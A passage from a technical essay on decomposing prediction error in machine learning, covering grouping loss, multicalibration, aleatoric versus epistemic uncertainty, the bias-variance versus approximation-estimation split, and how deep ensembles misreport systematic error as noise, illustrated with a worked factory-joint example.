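Under the squared loss (S − Y)², the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same forecast. For the joints, this is 0.4² = 0.16, on top of a Bayes risk of 0.09. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) obtain the same 0.16 from a constant forecast that ignores a single informative feature. They also show that under log loss the grouping loss equals the mutual information between outcome and inputs given the forecast, which is the information about the outcome that the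 inputs contain beyond what is in the forecast.

Recalibration replaces each forecast with a function of that forecast, so it cannot separate two joints that both received 0.5. A fitted model's coefficients are not exactly zero, however, so it might assign probabilities of 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 to the four kinds of joint. Strictly, each forecast then identifies one kind, and the whole error counts as calibration loss. In practice, analysts bin forecasts or smooth over neighbouring values, which merges the four kinds again and turns the error back into grouping loss.

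Grouping loss is hard to measure because ordinary data do not reveal Q. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound on it. Within each band of forecasts, the method uses some of the data to divide the cases into regions and the rest to measure the frequency of positive outcomes in each region. If the frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, the model has grouped unlike cases. The bound depends on the regions. Splitting the joints by bolt supplier alone gives a frequency of 0.5 on both sides and a bound of zero, and only a split by both suppliers gives the full 0.16.

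They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and recalibration did not remove it. On the standard ImageNet test set, the estimates were small or zero. A language model also had grouping loss on topics missing from its fine-tuning data, but no detectable grouping loss on the topics it had trained on. The low estimates are weaker evidence than the high ones, because each estimate is a lower bound, and the grouping loss inside the regions can be large even when that bound is near zero.

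### The cost of acting on 0.5

The factory can replace a joint before it loosens. Suppose that replacing a sound joint costs 1, and so does leaving one that later loosens. With f*, the factory would replace the mismatched joints and be wrong about one joint in ten, at an average cost of 0.1 per joint. With a forecast of 0.5 for every joint, it can replace all of them or none, and either policy costs 0.5 per joint, so the regret is 0.4 per joint.

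*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on this regret from the calibrated probability, the grouping loss and the costs. With these costs and a forecast exactly at the decision threshold, the regret must lie between 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 and √0.16 = 0.4, so the joints are the worst case. The paper also proves that no decision rule based on the forecast alone can beat recalibrating it and applying the threshold that the costs imply, so adjusting the threshold would not help the factory.

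Grouping loss matters less when one error costs much more than the other. If a loosened joint costs four times as much as a needless replacement, a joint is worth replacing whenever its probability of loosening is at least 0.2. A factory that relied on h* would replace every joint, at an average cost of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for f*. If a loosened joint costs more than nine times as much, even matched joints are worth replacing, so h* and f* lead to the same decisions and the same average cost.

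With equal costs, fitting the logistic model to more data would not settle the decisions either, because chance determines whether the fitted forecasts lie slightly above or below 0.5. In about one sample in six, the decisions are wrong for 30 per cent of joints, the lowest error rate possible with any rule in H. In another one in six they are wrong for 70 per cent, and in the rest for 50 per cent. A larger sample brings the forecasts closer to 0.5 but does not change these proportions.

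Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested whether their estimate of regret from grouping loss could show when a model needs more than recalibration, using 14 hate-speech datasets and six pretrained models. The estimate explained about half of the variation in how much better decisions were after further training than after recalibration. Calibration error and the Brier loss each explained a tenth or less.

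### Checking calibration within subgroups

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose a stronger requirement, motivated by fairness. A predictor is *multicalibrated* for a collection of possibly overlapping groups if it is approximately calibrated within every group. Without this requirement, a bank could give everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts would be calibrated, but the bank would turn away the members who were likely to repay.

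Whether h* passes a multicalibration test depends on the groups. It passes if each group consists of the joints with a given bolt supplier or a given nut supplier, because half the joints in every such group loosen. The conditions that defined h* guarantee this result by making its average forecast correct in any group defined by one of the model's features. If the groups combine both features, h* fails, because 90 per cent of joints with a B bolt and an A nut loosen. The multicalibration algorithm repeatedly corrects the forecasts in groups where they disagree with the outcomes, and with enough data on all four combinations it would turn h* into a close approximation of f*. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who developed the algorithm, prove that this kind of correction can start from any predictor without making it less accurate.

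*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with the same structure. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. Checking combinations of attributes exposes the problem, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The paper proves that finding a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning algorithms may find one on a particular dataset.

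Checking pairs of features can also miss an interaction. If a joint's chance of loosening depended on whether an odd number of three features were 1, every group defined by two of them would still have a frequency of 0.5, and h* would pass again. Checking each individual separately would catch every such failure, but *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that only the Bayes-optimal predictor passes that test. A small sample is not enough to find that predictor, much as it is not enough to guarantee coverage at every input.

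Less ambitious versions are already in use. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a production system that multicalibrates forecasts with boosted decision trees. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Platt scaling recalibrates a model by fitting a logistic curve to its scores. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove that the multicalibration error of such methods on the training data shrinks over successive rounds. Their experiments show that the analyst needs held-out data to decide when to stop.

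### Deleting a column turns the error into noise

Now suppose the factory never recorded where its nuts came from, so X₂ is missing from the data. The joints loosen as before. Half the joints with A bolts have B nuts, so joints with A bolts loosen with frequency (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5, as do joints with B bolts. The best possible forecast from the recorded inputs is now 0.5.

| | Both suppliers recorded | Bolt supplier only |
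|---|---|---|
| f* | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.5 |
| h* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bayes risk | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Approximation error | 0.368 | 0 |
| Risk of h* | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Both columns have the same forecasts and losses, but 0.368 nats have moved from approximation error to Bayes risk. The grouping loss is zero, and a multicalibration check finds nothing to correct. Even if labels were collected repeatedly for the same recorded inputs, their frequencies would match the forecast.

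The commuter's loss moved in the same way when her log had no column for the weather. The weather clearly affected her ride, but an analyst might delete the nut supplier in good faith, because it has no correlation with loosening on its own and a routine screen that tests one feature at a time would discard it.

Adding a feature can move loss the other way, as in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of overlapping classes. They point out that it also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data. For the factory, recording the nut supplier and adding the interaction raises the estimation error from about 1/n to 2/n, which is small compared with the 0.368 nats of loss it removes.

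In *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, engineers who assess the reliability of structures, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatory if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them as saying that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

Epistemic uncertainty can also make events depend on one another. Suppose ten joints in one machine all have A bolts, and their nuts came from a single box of unknown origin. An engineer who treated the joints as independent, each with a 0.5 chance of loosening, would put the chance that all ten loosen at 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand. But if the box came from supplier B, that chance is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and if it came from A, it is almost zero. Since the two suppliers are equally likely, the correct figure is the average of these, about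 17 per cent.

### Relative to the inputs, but not arbitrary

The distinction between modelling error and noise may seem arbitrary if deleting a column can turn one into the other. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the distinction a modelling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two categories have caused so much confusion that researchers should replace them with measures derived from the decision at hand.

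Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts as aleatoric whatever more data and better optimisation cannot remove, given the model class. By that definition, the 0.368 nats are aleatoric if the model lacks an interaction term, even when both suppliers are in the data. *JUCAL* (2026), like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, counts only the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew p(y | x) exactly, so the 0.368 nats are epistemic.

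Under that definition, the distinction depends on which inputs are recorded, but it is definite once they are fixed. The distribution P and the list of inputs determine p(y | x), which determines the Bayes risk for a given loss. The Bayes risk is 0.325 nats when both suppliers are recorded and 0.693 when only one is, whatever model the analyst chooses. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make this dependence explicit by adding a term to the decomposition for information that affects the outcome but is missing from the inputs. The 0.368-nat difference belongs to this term when the factory records only the bolt supplier, and becomes grouping loss when it records the nut supplier as well.

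"Irreducible" therefore means irreducible by collecting more examples with the same inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes the related argument that reducibility depends on both the uncertainty and the way data is acquired. A million more records of bolts alone would leave the factory's expected loss at 0.693 nats. An engineer who knew how mismatched joints behave could cut it to 0.325 for any joint by looking at the nut. Measuring how tightly workers fastened each joint might reduce it further. Some randomness may remain whatever inputs are added, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* gives radioactive decay as an example, but we cannot tell from a Bayes risk computed from a dataset how much of that risk comes from such randomness.

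An individual's risk also depends on the choice of inputs. A joint with an A bolt and a B nut has a 50 per cent chance of loosening given only its bolt and a 90 per cent chance given both parts, and both figures are correct. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, describe the same difficulty in medicine, where it is called the reference class problem. A patient belongs to many groups, and the choice of predictors determines which group her risk is based on.

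They also measured how much risk estimates for the same patient can vary when the predictors stay fixed. They trained thousands of models on the same six predictors, using synthetic data based on real patients with ovarian tumours, and applied the models to 100 real patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95 per cent of a patient's estimated cancer risks spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training cases and 0.04 with 10,000. When the type of model, the measurement definitions and the source hospital varied too, the span was 0.39 even with 10,000 cases, although the models' average performance hardly changed.

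## Regression trees: why approximation error is not the same as bias

Barreñada and colleagues trained models on many different samples to see how far one patient's estimated risk would move. Statisticians define bias and variance by imagining the same exercise. Suppose an analyst could draw many training sets of the same size, train a predictor h̃ on each, and average their predictions at every input. Call the average predictor h̄. Under squared loss,

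- bias = E[(f*(X) − h̄(X))²]
- variance = E[(h̃(X) − h̄(X))²], averaged over training sets as well as inputs

and the expected risk is the Bayes risk plus the bias plus the variance. (Many textbooks call the first term "squared bias".)

Over many ten-ride logs, the commuter's guess would average 26, which is h*. Her bias is therefore 24, the same as her approximation error, and her variance is 40/10 = 4, the same as her expected estimation error.

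The two divisions are easy to confuse because they agree in simple cases like this one, and because each has one term that tends to fall as H grows and another that tends to rise. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* traces the idea of such a trade-off to a 1952 paper by Grenander, who called it an "uncertainty principle", and credits Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat with bringing the bias-variance decomposition to machine learning in 1992. Brown and Ali list more than a dozen papers, theses and sets of lecture slides that equate or blur the two divisions. In one of them, a widely cited 2002 survey, Cucker and Smale state that the bias is the approximation error.

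### Brown and Ali's theorem

Both divisions split the same quantity, the expected excess risk of a trained predictor over f*, but at different points. Learning theory splits it at R(h*), and the bias–variance decomposition at R(h̄), the risk of the average predictor. Brown and Ali name the differences that connect the two, writing E_D for an average over training sets:

- estimation bias = R(h̄) − R(h*)
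- estimation variance = E_D[R(ĥ)] − R(h̄)
- optimisation error = E_D[R(h̃) − R(ĥ)]

The first two add up to the expected estimation error. The third is the cost of training that stops short of ĥ. Their theorem is then

bias = approximation error + estimation bias

variance = optimisation error + estimation variance

For squared loss, the excess risk of any predictor over f* is its mean squared distance from f*, so the bias equals R(h̄) − R(f*). Adding and subtracting R(h*) gives the first line. At each input, the average squared error of the trained predictors equals the squared error of their average plus their variance. The variance is therefore E_D[R(h̃)] − R(h̄), and adding and subtracting E_D[R(ĥ)] gives the second line.

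### Two stumps and their average

A regression tree splits the inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts a constant for each final group, or leaf. A tree with one question is a stump. Brown and Ali take two stumps that might result from different training sets:

| Input | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1.6 | 6.1 | 7 | 6.55 |
| 1.6 ≤ x < 2.1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| x ≥ 2.1 | 9 | 9.8 | 9.4 |

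The average h̄ has three steps, and a stump has at most two, so h̄ lies outside H. It can therefore have a lower risk than h*, in which case the estimation bias is negative.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 3], training returns each stump half the time, and the true mean outcomes are exactly 6.55, 8 and 9.4. Then h̄ equals f* and the bias is zero. The best single stump splits at 1.6, predicting 6.55 below the split and 8.9 above it, and has an approximation error of 0.21. The estimation bias is therefore −0.21. Each trained stump has an excess risk of 0.32, all of which is variance.

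Bias and approximation error can also differ when the truth does not match the average exactly. If the mean outcome rose in a straight line from 5.5 at x = 0 to 10 at x = 3, the bias would be 0.34 and the approximation error 0.42.

The expected estimation error cannot be negative, so when the estimation bias is negative, the estimation variance must be at least as large as the amount by which the bias falls below the approximation error. Brown and Ali point out that this forces a trade-off, whatever happens to the other terms.

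It also affects what retraining can reveal about H. The stumps have no model uncertainty under Jiménez and colleagues' definition, which starts from the average trained predictor, even though every stump in H is wrong.

Analysts can exploit the difference by averaging trees. They rarely have many training sets to grow trees on, so a random forest approximates this by growing many trees on resampled versions of one dataset, with a random choice of features at each split. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) notes that the expected tree need not belong to the class of trees, and that forests can represent a richer set of functions. At any input, a tree grown until it fits every example predicts a single training outcome, whereas a forest of B such trees can average as many as B different outcomes.

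Breiman, who introduced random forests in 2001, remarked that they seemed to reduce bias by a mechanism that was "not obvious". *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* (2024) argues that choosing features at random lets a forest capture patterns that trees randomised only by resampling the data tend to miss. Arlot and Genuer (2014), in *Analysis of purely random forests bias*, prove for simplified forests that the bias of an infinite forest falls faster than that of a single tree as the trees get larger. They too call this quantity "the approximation error (the bias)", although each tree in the forest is no more flexible than a single tree.

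### Tree depth and nearest neighbours

Brown and Ali also measured the terms in a simulation. They drew inputs between 0 and 15 and set y = x + 5 sin(2x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. They trained regression trees of increasing depth on 1,000 independent samples of 100 examples each, and computed the risks on a grid of 15,000 points.

The bias fell as the trees got deeper and was about zero beyond depth 6, while the variance rose until the trees overfitted. The approximation error stayed above zero, so the estimation bias had to be negative. The pattern was similar for k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the k closest training examples and becomes more flexible as k falls.

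Brown and Ali took h* to be the best of their 1,000 trained models, not the best of all trees of that depth, so their figure is only an upper bound on the approximation error of the full class. For deep trees the bound is loose. A tree of depth 7 can have 128 leaves, and splits at equal intervals would reduce its approximation error to about 0.06, compared with a Bayes risk of 9. But a tree grown that deep on 100 examples has only one or two outcomes in most of its leaves and fits much of their noise, so even the best of 1,000 would have an excess risk far above 0.06. The true approximation error is still positive, because a finite number of steps cannot reproduce a smooth curve, but it is much smaller than the experiment's estimate.

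### When the average stays inside H

The average of several straight lines is a straight line, so for linear models under squared loss, h̄ belongs to H. Its risk therefore cannot be lower than that of h*, and the bias is at least as large as the approximation error.

Brown and Ali extend the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of losses of the form

B(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q)·(p − q)

where φ is a strictly convex function. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared loss, and another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to log loss. They build on a bias–variance decomposition that David Pfau derived in 2013 and that *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) sets out. The theorem keeps its form, but h̄(x) becomes the prediction z that minimises the average of B(z, h̃(x)) over training sets. For log loss, this is the geometric mean of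 the forecasts, rescaled to add up to one. If training gives a forecast of 0.5 on half the samples and 0.9 on the other half, h̄ is 0.75 and not 0.7.

With this kind of average, logistic regression behaves like fitting a straight line under squared loss. The average of several logistic models is the logistic model with their average coefficients, so it stays in H. In the factory example, the bias of the model without an interaction is therefore at least 0.368 nats.

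Not every loss allows a bias–variance decomposition of this form. Brown and Ali left open exactly which losses do, and *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) shows that, up to a change of variables, only Bregman divergences do, which excludes 0–1 loss. For 0–1 loss, we can still compare R(h̄) with R(f*) and R(h*) if we take h̄ to be the majority vote. A majority vote of classifiers with straight boundaries can have a boundary that is not straight, so it too may have lower risk than anything in H.

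### Least squares and ridge regression

Brown and Ali state that the two divisions give the same numbers for ordinary least squares. They reason that least squares is unbiased, meaning that its coefficients, averaged over training sets, equal those of h*, so h̄ = h* and the estimation bias is zero.

This is correct if H contains f*. It usually fails in finite samples if the true relationship is curved and the inputs are random. Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu (2019) give a small example in *Unbiased estimators for random design regression*, with two equally likely points, (1, 1) and (2, 1), and an H that contains lines through the origin. The best slope is (1 + 2)/(1 + 4) = 0.6. A learner who sees only one point gets a slope of 1 from the first or 0.5 from the second, which average 0.75. The approximation error is 0.10 and the bias is 0.16, so the estimation bias is 0.06.

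The average fitted slope is off because both points are equally likely to determine it, even though the second has four times as much influence on the best slope. Dereziński and colleagues show that drawing the points with probabilities proportional to x² brings the average back to 0.6, and they extend this correction to any number of features.

Gao and Ding (2026) state in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* that with random inputs and a misspecified model, least squares is biased for the coefficients of h* but converges to them as the sample grows. They add that if the inputs are fixed in advance, least squares is unbiased for a different target, the line that best fits the true means at those inputs.

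The discrepancy hardly matters in larger samples. For the straight line fitted to Y = X² + ε, the fitted intercept is on average about 0.27/n below 1/3, and the slope averages zero. With 100 examples, the estimation bias is about 0.000007, compared with an approximation error of 0.089. So Brown and Ali's claim is a very good approximation in that example, though not an identity.

Unlike least squares, ridge regression can be biased even when H contains f*. It adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the sum of squared errors, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Suppose that Y = X plus noise with variance 10, that X is either 1 or −1, and that the learner fits a slope to ten examples. The least-squares slope averages the true value, 1, and has a variance of 1. Ridge regression with λ = 10 halves every estimate, so the average slope is 0.5, and the squared bias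 and the variance are both 0.25. The approximation error is zero, so all of the bias is estimation bias. The bias is still worth accepting, because the expected excess risk falls from 1 to 0.5.

The table applies the theorem to the three examples, assuming that the two stumps minimise the empirical risk on their training sets:

| | Two stumps | Least squares on one of two points | Ridge regression |
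|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Estimation bias | −0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| **Bias** | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Optimisation error | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Estimation variance | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| **Variance** | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The optimisation error of ridge regression is negative, as the commuter's was when her algorithm stopped early at 27 minutes.

### Letting the hypothesis space grow

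More data could not bring the commuter or the analyst closer to f* than h* is, because they kept H fixed. A learner who enlarges H as the sample grows can remove the approximation error in the limit.

Take Brown and Ali's curve again, and predict it with m steps of equal width, each set to the mean of the outcomes that fall in it. The approximation error is about 940/m², because narrower steps follow the curve more closely. The estimation error is about 9m/n, because each step has a share of about n/m examples with a noise variance of 9. The best number of steps grows with the cube root of n:

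| n | Steps | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 0.057 | 0.115 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 593 | 0.0027 | 0.0053 | 0.008 |

A learner who stayed with 59 steps would never get the excess risk below 0.27.

A learner does not know the curve and has to choose the size of H from data. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed, orders hypothesis spaces by size and picks the one with the lowest sum of empirical risk and a penalty for size. For a space of N classifiers, one such penalty is √((ln N + ln 40)/(2n)), which with 95 per cent probability bounds the amount by which risk exceeds empirical risk. Suppose the best of ten classifiers is wrong on 20 per cent of the sample, and the best of a million is wrong on 15 per cent. With 200 examples the sums are 0.32 and 0.36, so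 the learner picks the small space. With 2,000 they are 0.24 and 0.22, so it picks the large one. Another approach is to choose using held-out data. Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, uses this method to prove that several kinds of classifier, including binary trees, are consistent, meaning that their risk approaches the Bayes risk as the sample grows.

H must not grow too fast. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a case in which the label is positive with probability 0.9 at every input, so the Bayes risk under 0–1 loss is 0.1. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example is wrong with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, however large the sample. In 1977 Stone proved that voting among the k nearest examples reaches the Bayes risk for every distribution, provided that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. No classifier had previously been proved to do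 this.

Trees need more conditions because the usual algorithm, CART, picks whichever single split reduces the loss most at each step instead of searching for the best tree. *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) identifies the resulting optimisation error as the main difficulty in analysing CART, and notes that when f* has certain symmetries, the first split only fits noise. The factory's joints have this kind of symmetry. A two-level tree could represent f* exactly, but splitting on either supplier alone does not reduce the expected loss, so an algorithm that stopped when no single split helped would never find that tree.

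*A Bregman Perspective on Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) states that the original CART algorithm has no general consistency theorem. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) proves that, under conditions on f*, CART is consistent if the depth grows slowly with the sample size n, for example as half of log₂ n. With 65,536 examples, that depth is 8, so the tree has at most 256 leaves, with an average of at least 256 examples per leaf.

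These results concern the average over inputs. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) proves that a close variant of CART can fail to converge at particular inputs, even if the depth grows only like log log n, which is less than 3 for a million examples. The algorithm tends to put some splits very near the edge of the input range, so the leaf between the split and the edge contains only a few examples. Too few inputs fall there to affect the average risk much, but predictions for them stay noisy however large the sample is.

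### No guaranteed rate

In the table of steps, the excess risk fell a hundredfold when the sample grew a thousandfold. That rate depends on how steep the curve is, and no rate holds without some assumption such as a limit on steepness. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, shows that for any classification method and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the method's error exceeds the Bayes risk by more than the sequence's nth term at infinitely many sample sizes n. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) stress that the same distribution is bad at all those sample sizes, whereas in ordinary worst-case bounds the bad distribution changes with n.

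Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and a coin toss permanently fixes each number's label. The labels have no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero, but a learner can only guess the label of a number missing from the sample, and it is wrong half the time on average. As the sample grows, the total probability of the missing numbers can shrink as slowly as we like. If it shrinks like 1/ln n, where n is the sample size, going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the error.

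*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) classifies the possible rates when there is no noise and H contains classifiers with errors as close to zero as one likes. Apart from trivial cases, the best guaranteed rate for any H is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) allows noisy labels and a misspecified H, and finds four possible rates: exponential for a finite H, nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

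The fast rates describe convergence to h*. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, convergence can be arbitrarily slow in a space large enough to contain f* for every distribution. A learner can therefore be guaranteed a rate of convergence to h*, or eventual convergence to f*, but we need assumptions about P to know how much approximation error remains at a given sample size.

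## Deep ensembles: systematic error reported as noise

Averaging several neural networks improves predictions, much as averaging trees does in a random forest. Many researchers also treat the scatter among the networks' predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If ten separately trained networks give different answers for an input, they probably haven't learned much about inputs of that kind. But they can also agree because they all make the same mistake, and then the scatter is small even though the error is large.

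### How an ensemble yields two uncertainties

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, set out the usual recipe. For regression, each network has two outputs at every input x, a mean μ(x) and a variance s²(x). Training minimises the log loss of a Gaussian with that mean and variance, which up to a constant is

½ log s²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2s²(x))

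A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but raises the first term, so the best variance depends on how large the errors usually are.

A deep ensemble has five networks by default, all trained on the whole dataset. They differ only because each starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different random order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the dataset with replacement, but this made the predictions worse. Such a sample contains about 63 per cent of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

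The ensemble's forecast is an equal mixture of the M Gaussians. If μ̄(x) is the average of their means, the variance of the mixture is

(1/M) Σ sₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σ (μₘ(x) − μ̄(x))²

The original recipe uses the total variance to approximate the mixture by a single Gaussian. Researchers now commonly interpret the average variance (left) as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement (right) as epistemic uncertainty.

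### Why the fitted variance absorbs error

Under squared loss, as in the bus example, the expected loss of a guess is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance from the guess to the true mean, f*(x). If f̂(x) is the mean output of a trained network and σ²(x) is the noise variance, the expected squared miss on a new case at x is therefore

E[(Y − f̂(x))² | x] = σ²(x) + (f*(x) − f̂(x))²

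Setting the derivative of the expected Gaussian loss to zero shows that the best variance output is exactly this expected squared miss. So even a perfectly fitted variance equals the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. In the same way, the Gaussian model built on a straight line had a best variance of 0.129 when the noise variance was only 0.04.

Suppose the true mean at an input is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The five networks in an ensemble predict means of 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64, and each predicts the best variance given its own mean.

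| | True value | Ensemble's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.01 | 0.1708 |
| Squared error of the average prediction | 0.16 | 0.0008 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.1716 |

The total is almost right, so it does show that predictions here are poor. But nearly all of it is classed as noise that more data could not remove, whereas 94 per cent of the real expected loss is error that a better network would not make. An engineer who used the split to decide where to collect more data would skip this input.

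The identity applies to new cases. When a network has started to fit the noise, its errors on its own training examples are too small, which lowers the variance output. The output can therefore be too low where the network overfits and too high where it underfits.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive the same overestimate and propose a partial remedy. Their method also estimates the noise in each training example, and requires the standardised estimates to have mean zero and variance one. The estimated noise variance then exceeds the true one by the variance of the network's error across inputs, instead of by the error's mean square. This helps if the predictions are too high or too low on average, but it would not help the straight line, whose errors already average zero. Other changes to training, such as fitting the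 mean before the variance, can improve the predicted mean, but Jiménez and colleagues point out that any remaining error is still counted in the estimated variance.

### A curve that is hard to learn on one side

Jiménez and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on data with a known source:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + ε

The noise is Gaussian with variance x⁴, and the inputs follow a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and is concentrated near 1. Between 0 and 0.2 the sine goes through about seven full cycles, but only 7 per cent of the inputs fall there, so 100 examples give about one per cycle. The noise variance there is tiny, at most 0.0016. Above 0.4 the curve falls smoothly from about 0.9 to 0.1, while the noise variance rises to 1. A good method should find high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

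The ensemble had ten networks, each with four hidden layers of 100 units, and training sets of 50, 100 or 500 examples. On the left, the networks failed to follow the curve, their average predicted variance was far above the true noise, and their disagreement was low. More data improved the noise estimates on the right but not on the left, where the networks agreed more closely but were still wrong. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the outcomes lie roughly symmetrically around the fitted curve, so that misfit looks like noise.

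They also measured how much the predictions would vary if the whole study were repeated. They drew 20 datasets from the formula and trained ten networks with different random weights on each. The predictions of these 200 networks make up what they call the *reference distribution*. If D is the dataset and γ stands for the random choices made in training, the variance of a prediction splits into two parts:

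Var(f̂(x)) = E_D[Var_γ(f̂(x))] + Var_D(E_γ[f̂(x)])

The *procedural variance*, on the left, is the typical scatter among networks trained on the same data. The *data variance*, on the right, is the scatter between datasets after averaging over the random choices. Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same dataset, so the ensemble can estimate only the procedural variance. The commuter's method has no random steps, so ten commuters with the same log would all get an answer of 28 minutes, with no disagreement. Yet the answer would vary between logs of ten rides, with a variance of 4.

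In the experiment, procedural variance was larger than data variance at almost every input. The ensemble's disagreement roughly matched the procedural variance and was smaller than the total variance.

Training each network on a different bootstrap sample is one way to try to supply the missing part, but a bootstrap sample can only reuse the outcomes in the original dataset. In Jiménez and colleagues' experiment, the bootstrap ensemble's disagreement was as far below the reference variance as the deep ensemble's. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses bootstrap samples to compare the two sources of scatter, training one ensemble on the original dataset and one on each of several bootstrap versions.

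### Other methods, and taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues ran eight methods on the same problem. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a single network at each prediction, and evidential regression trains a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximate a Bayesian posterior over a network's weights. The table gives each method's average epistemic variance and the average error of its mean prediction.

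| Method | Variance, n = 100 | Error, n = 100 | Variance, n = 500 | Error, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.147 | 0.004 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.125 | 0.003 | 0.085 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.190 | 0.008 | 0.119 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.008 | 0.172 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.269 | 0.013 | 0.168 |
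| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.127 | 0.009 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.179 | 0.378 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.133 | 0.487 | 0.115 |

We have to square the errors to compare them with variances. For the deep ensemble with 100 examples, the average error of 0.147 squares to about 0.022, three times the disagreement. The average squared error is larger than this, because errors that vary in size have an average square above the square of their average.

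Jiménez and colleagues state that the epistemic estimates of all the methods fell systematically below the reference variance, but in their own averages the last three methods in the table were above it with 100 examples. They attribute these high figures to a failure to learn the function rather than to a correct account of the variance. This may well be correct, since the Laplace approximation's variance of 4.2 is very large for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. But that explanation also weakens their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on what we could still learn.

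They repeated the exercise on 1.2 million New York taxi trips from 2016, predicting the logarithm of a trip's duration from 14 features. They couldn't draw new datasets from the city, so they split the data into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 trips and trained five networks on each. The reference variance comes to 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural and 0.0033 came from the data. A deep ensemble trained on 1 per cent of the trips had a disagreement of 0.0083, about two thirds of the reference variance. The disagreement was too low for most test trips, though the paper's text and a caption imply different shares, 80 and 70 per cent.

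The taxi data give weaker support to the claim about inflated noise. Jiménez and colleagues used 0.1218, the average variance output of five networks trained on all the trips, as a proxy for the true noise. The small ensemble's figure was 0.1222, so there was almost no inflation on average, although the gap was larger where predictions were worse. But the proxy is also a fitted variance, so any error that the small ensemble shares with those five networks would raise both figures.

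### Whether flexible networks still have systematic error

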